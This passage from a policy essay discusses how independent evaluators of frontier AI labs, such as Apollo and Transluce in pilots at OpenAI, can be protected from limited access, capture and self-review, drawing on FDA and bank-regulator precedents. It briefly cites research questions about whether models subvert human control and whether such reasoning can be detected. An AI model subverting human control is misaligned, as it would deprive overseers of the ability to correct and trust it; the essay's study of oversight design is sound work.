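Apollo has sent six people for four months and organised its work around the questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026): whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring such behaviour out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may also explain publicly how its conditions limited its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI had limited its access, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could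 leave Apollo without a definitive answer.

An advance agreement could start from questions like these. For each claim in the safety argument, the developer and reviewer could write down what access the reviewer needs to check it. If the developer later refuses that access, the claim remains unproven and can't be used to support a release. In a voluntary pilot, an assessor who can't reach an answer can only report that they couldn't.

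Neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators will approve a pass criterion or decide on a release. These evaluators are therefore at less risk of reviewing their own work than a reviewer who agrees to a plan in advance. If they helped write plans, they would need stronger protection than these pilots provide.

### GovAI's design questions

In a paper GovAI published in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a company and its evaluators to settle before an assessment starts: which systems the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and whom they can turn to if the company ignores a serious problem.

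They want evaluators to have access like an employee's. The company should also grant evaluators' other requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly and say whether any redactions matter to their conclusions. A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board. As the practice matures, the worst of these should go to the government.

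The paper also mentions exit clauses as a way to reassure nervous companies. These could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Including one in an advance agreement would be a mistake, because a developer could read a damaging draft and leave, and the public would never know what the reviewer had found. Withdrawal after testing has started should count as a failure, just as a missing test result does.

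### What independence costs in time

Early agreement is meant to shorten the wait before release, so a remedy that brings the wait back has little value. The table gives rough guesses for the hypothetical ten-week review, in which five weeks of work remain after training.

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | Extra work | Delay to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people advise and decide | Self-review | About a week for each decider to learn the plan | None if they do it during training |
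| Published meeting records | Capture, private promises | About two hours per meeting | None |
| Outside panel for contested plans | Self-review, capture | Two to four weeks per dispute | None during training, two to four weeks afterwards |
| Rotation of reviewers | Capture | About two months for each newcomer to learn the company's systems | None between models, several weeks in mid-review |
| Funding from elsewhere | Financial dependence | Possibly years to set up | None once it exists |

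Separating the people who advise from those who decide deals most directly with self-review. But if the deciders have to accept the plan as written, its faults stay in, and if they can reopen everything after the tests, the developer has no real agreement. A reasonable compromise is for the deciders to accept or reject the finished draft during training, without having helped to write it. They would still have approved any bad test in it, but they wouldn't have designed it. Small institutes may not have two teams for biology or cybersecurity. Two countries' institutes could take turns advising and deciding, if the developer trusted both with its secrets.

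Recording 40 meetings a year, at two hours each, would take one person only two working weeks. But FDA staff didn't always follow the agency's rules for recording its meetings with Biogen. A better rule would be that advice doesn't count unless it appears in the record. The developer would then make sure that somebody wrote it down. The reviewer could publish the dates, attendees and subjects straight away, and the details once they are no longer sensitive.

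An outside panel takes longer, so it should hear only serious disputes, such as when the reviewer's own specialists disagree about a threshold. It also needs to see the decision the reviewer is actually considering. The aducanumab panel advised on ordinary approval, and the FDA then approved the drug by a different route. If a reviewer wants to pass a model on a new argument, the panel should see that argument first, even if this delays the release.

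When reviewers rotate, the team loses knowledge as well as working time. If a reviewer keeps six people at a company and replaces three each year, and each newcomer needs two months to become useful, the team loses six of its 72 months of work a year, or about 8%. Bank regulators haven't settled how to handle this either. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reported that in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for not requiring case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. In September another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, limited how many days examiners can spend at a bank. That should also reduce familiarity, but it gives examiners less chance of finding problems, and Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould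 limiting examiner time at banks*, describes it as part of a push to narrow supervision.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect secrets. A similar wait before joining the developer itself would address capture. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. A waiting period doesn't delay a review, but it could deter specialists who would be giving up a well-paid job.

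Evaluators have made more progress on their own with independent funding than with any other remedy. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a well-known evaluator can raise large sums quickly. But donors have their own priorities and can change their minds. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would be steadier if a public body collected it and assigned the reviewers, but that would require legislation.

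A reviewer with outside funding still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests. The two also intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report. A reviewer with a legal right to return wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.
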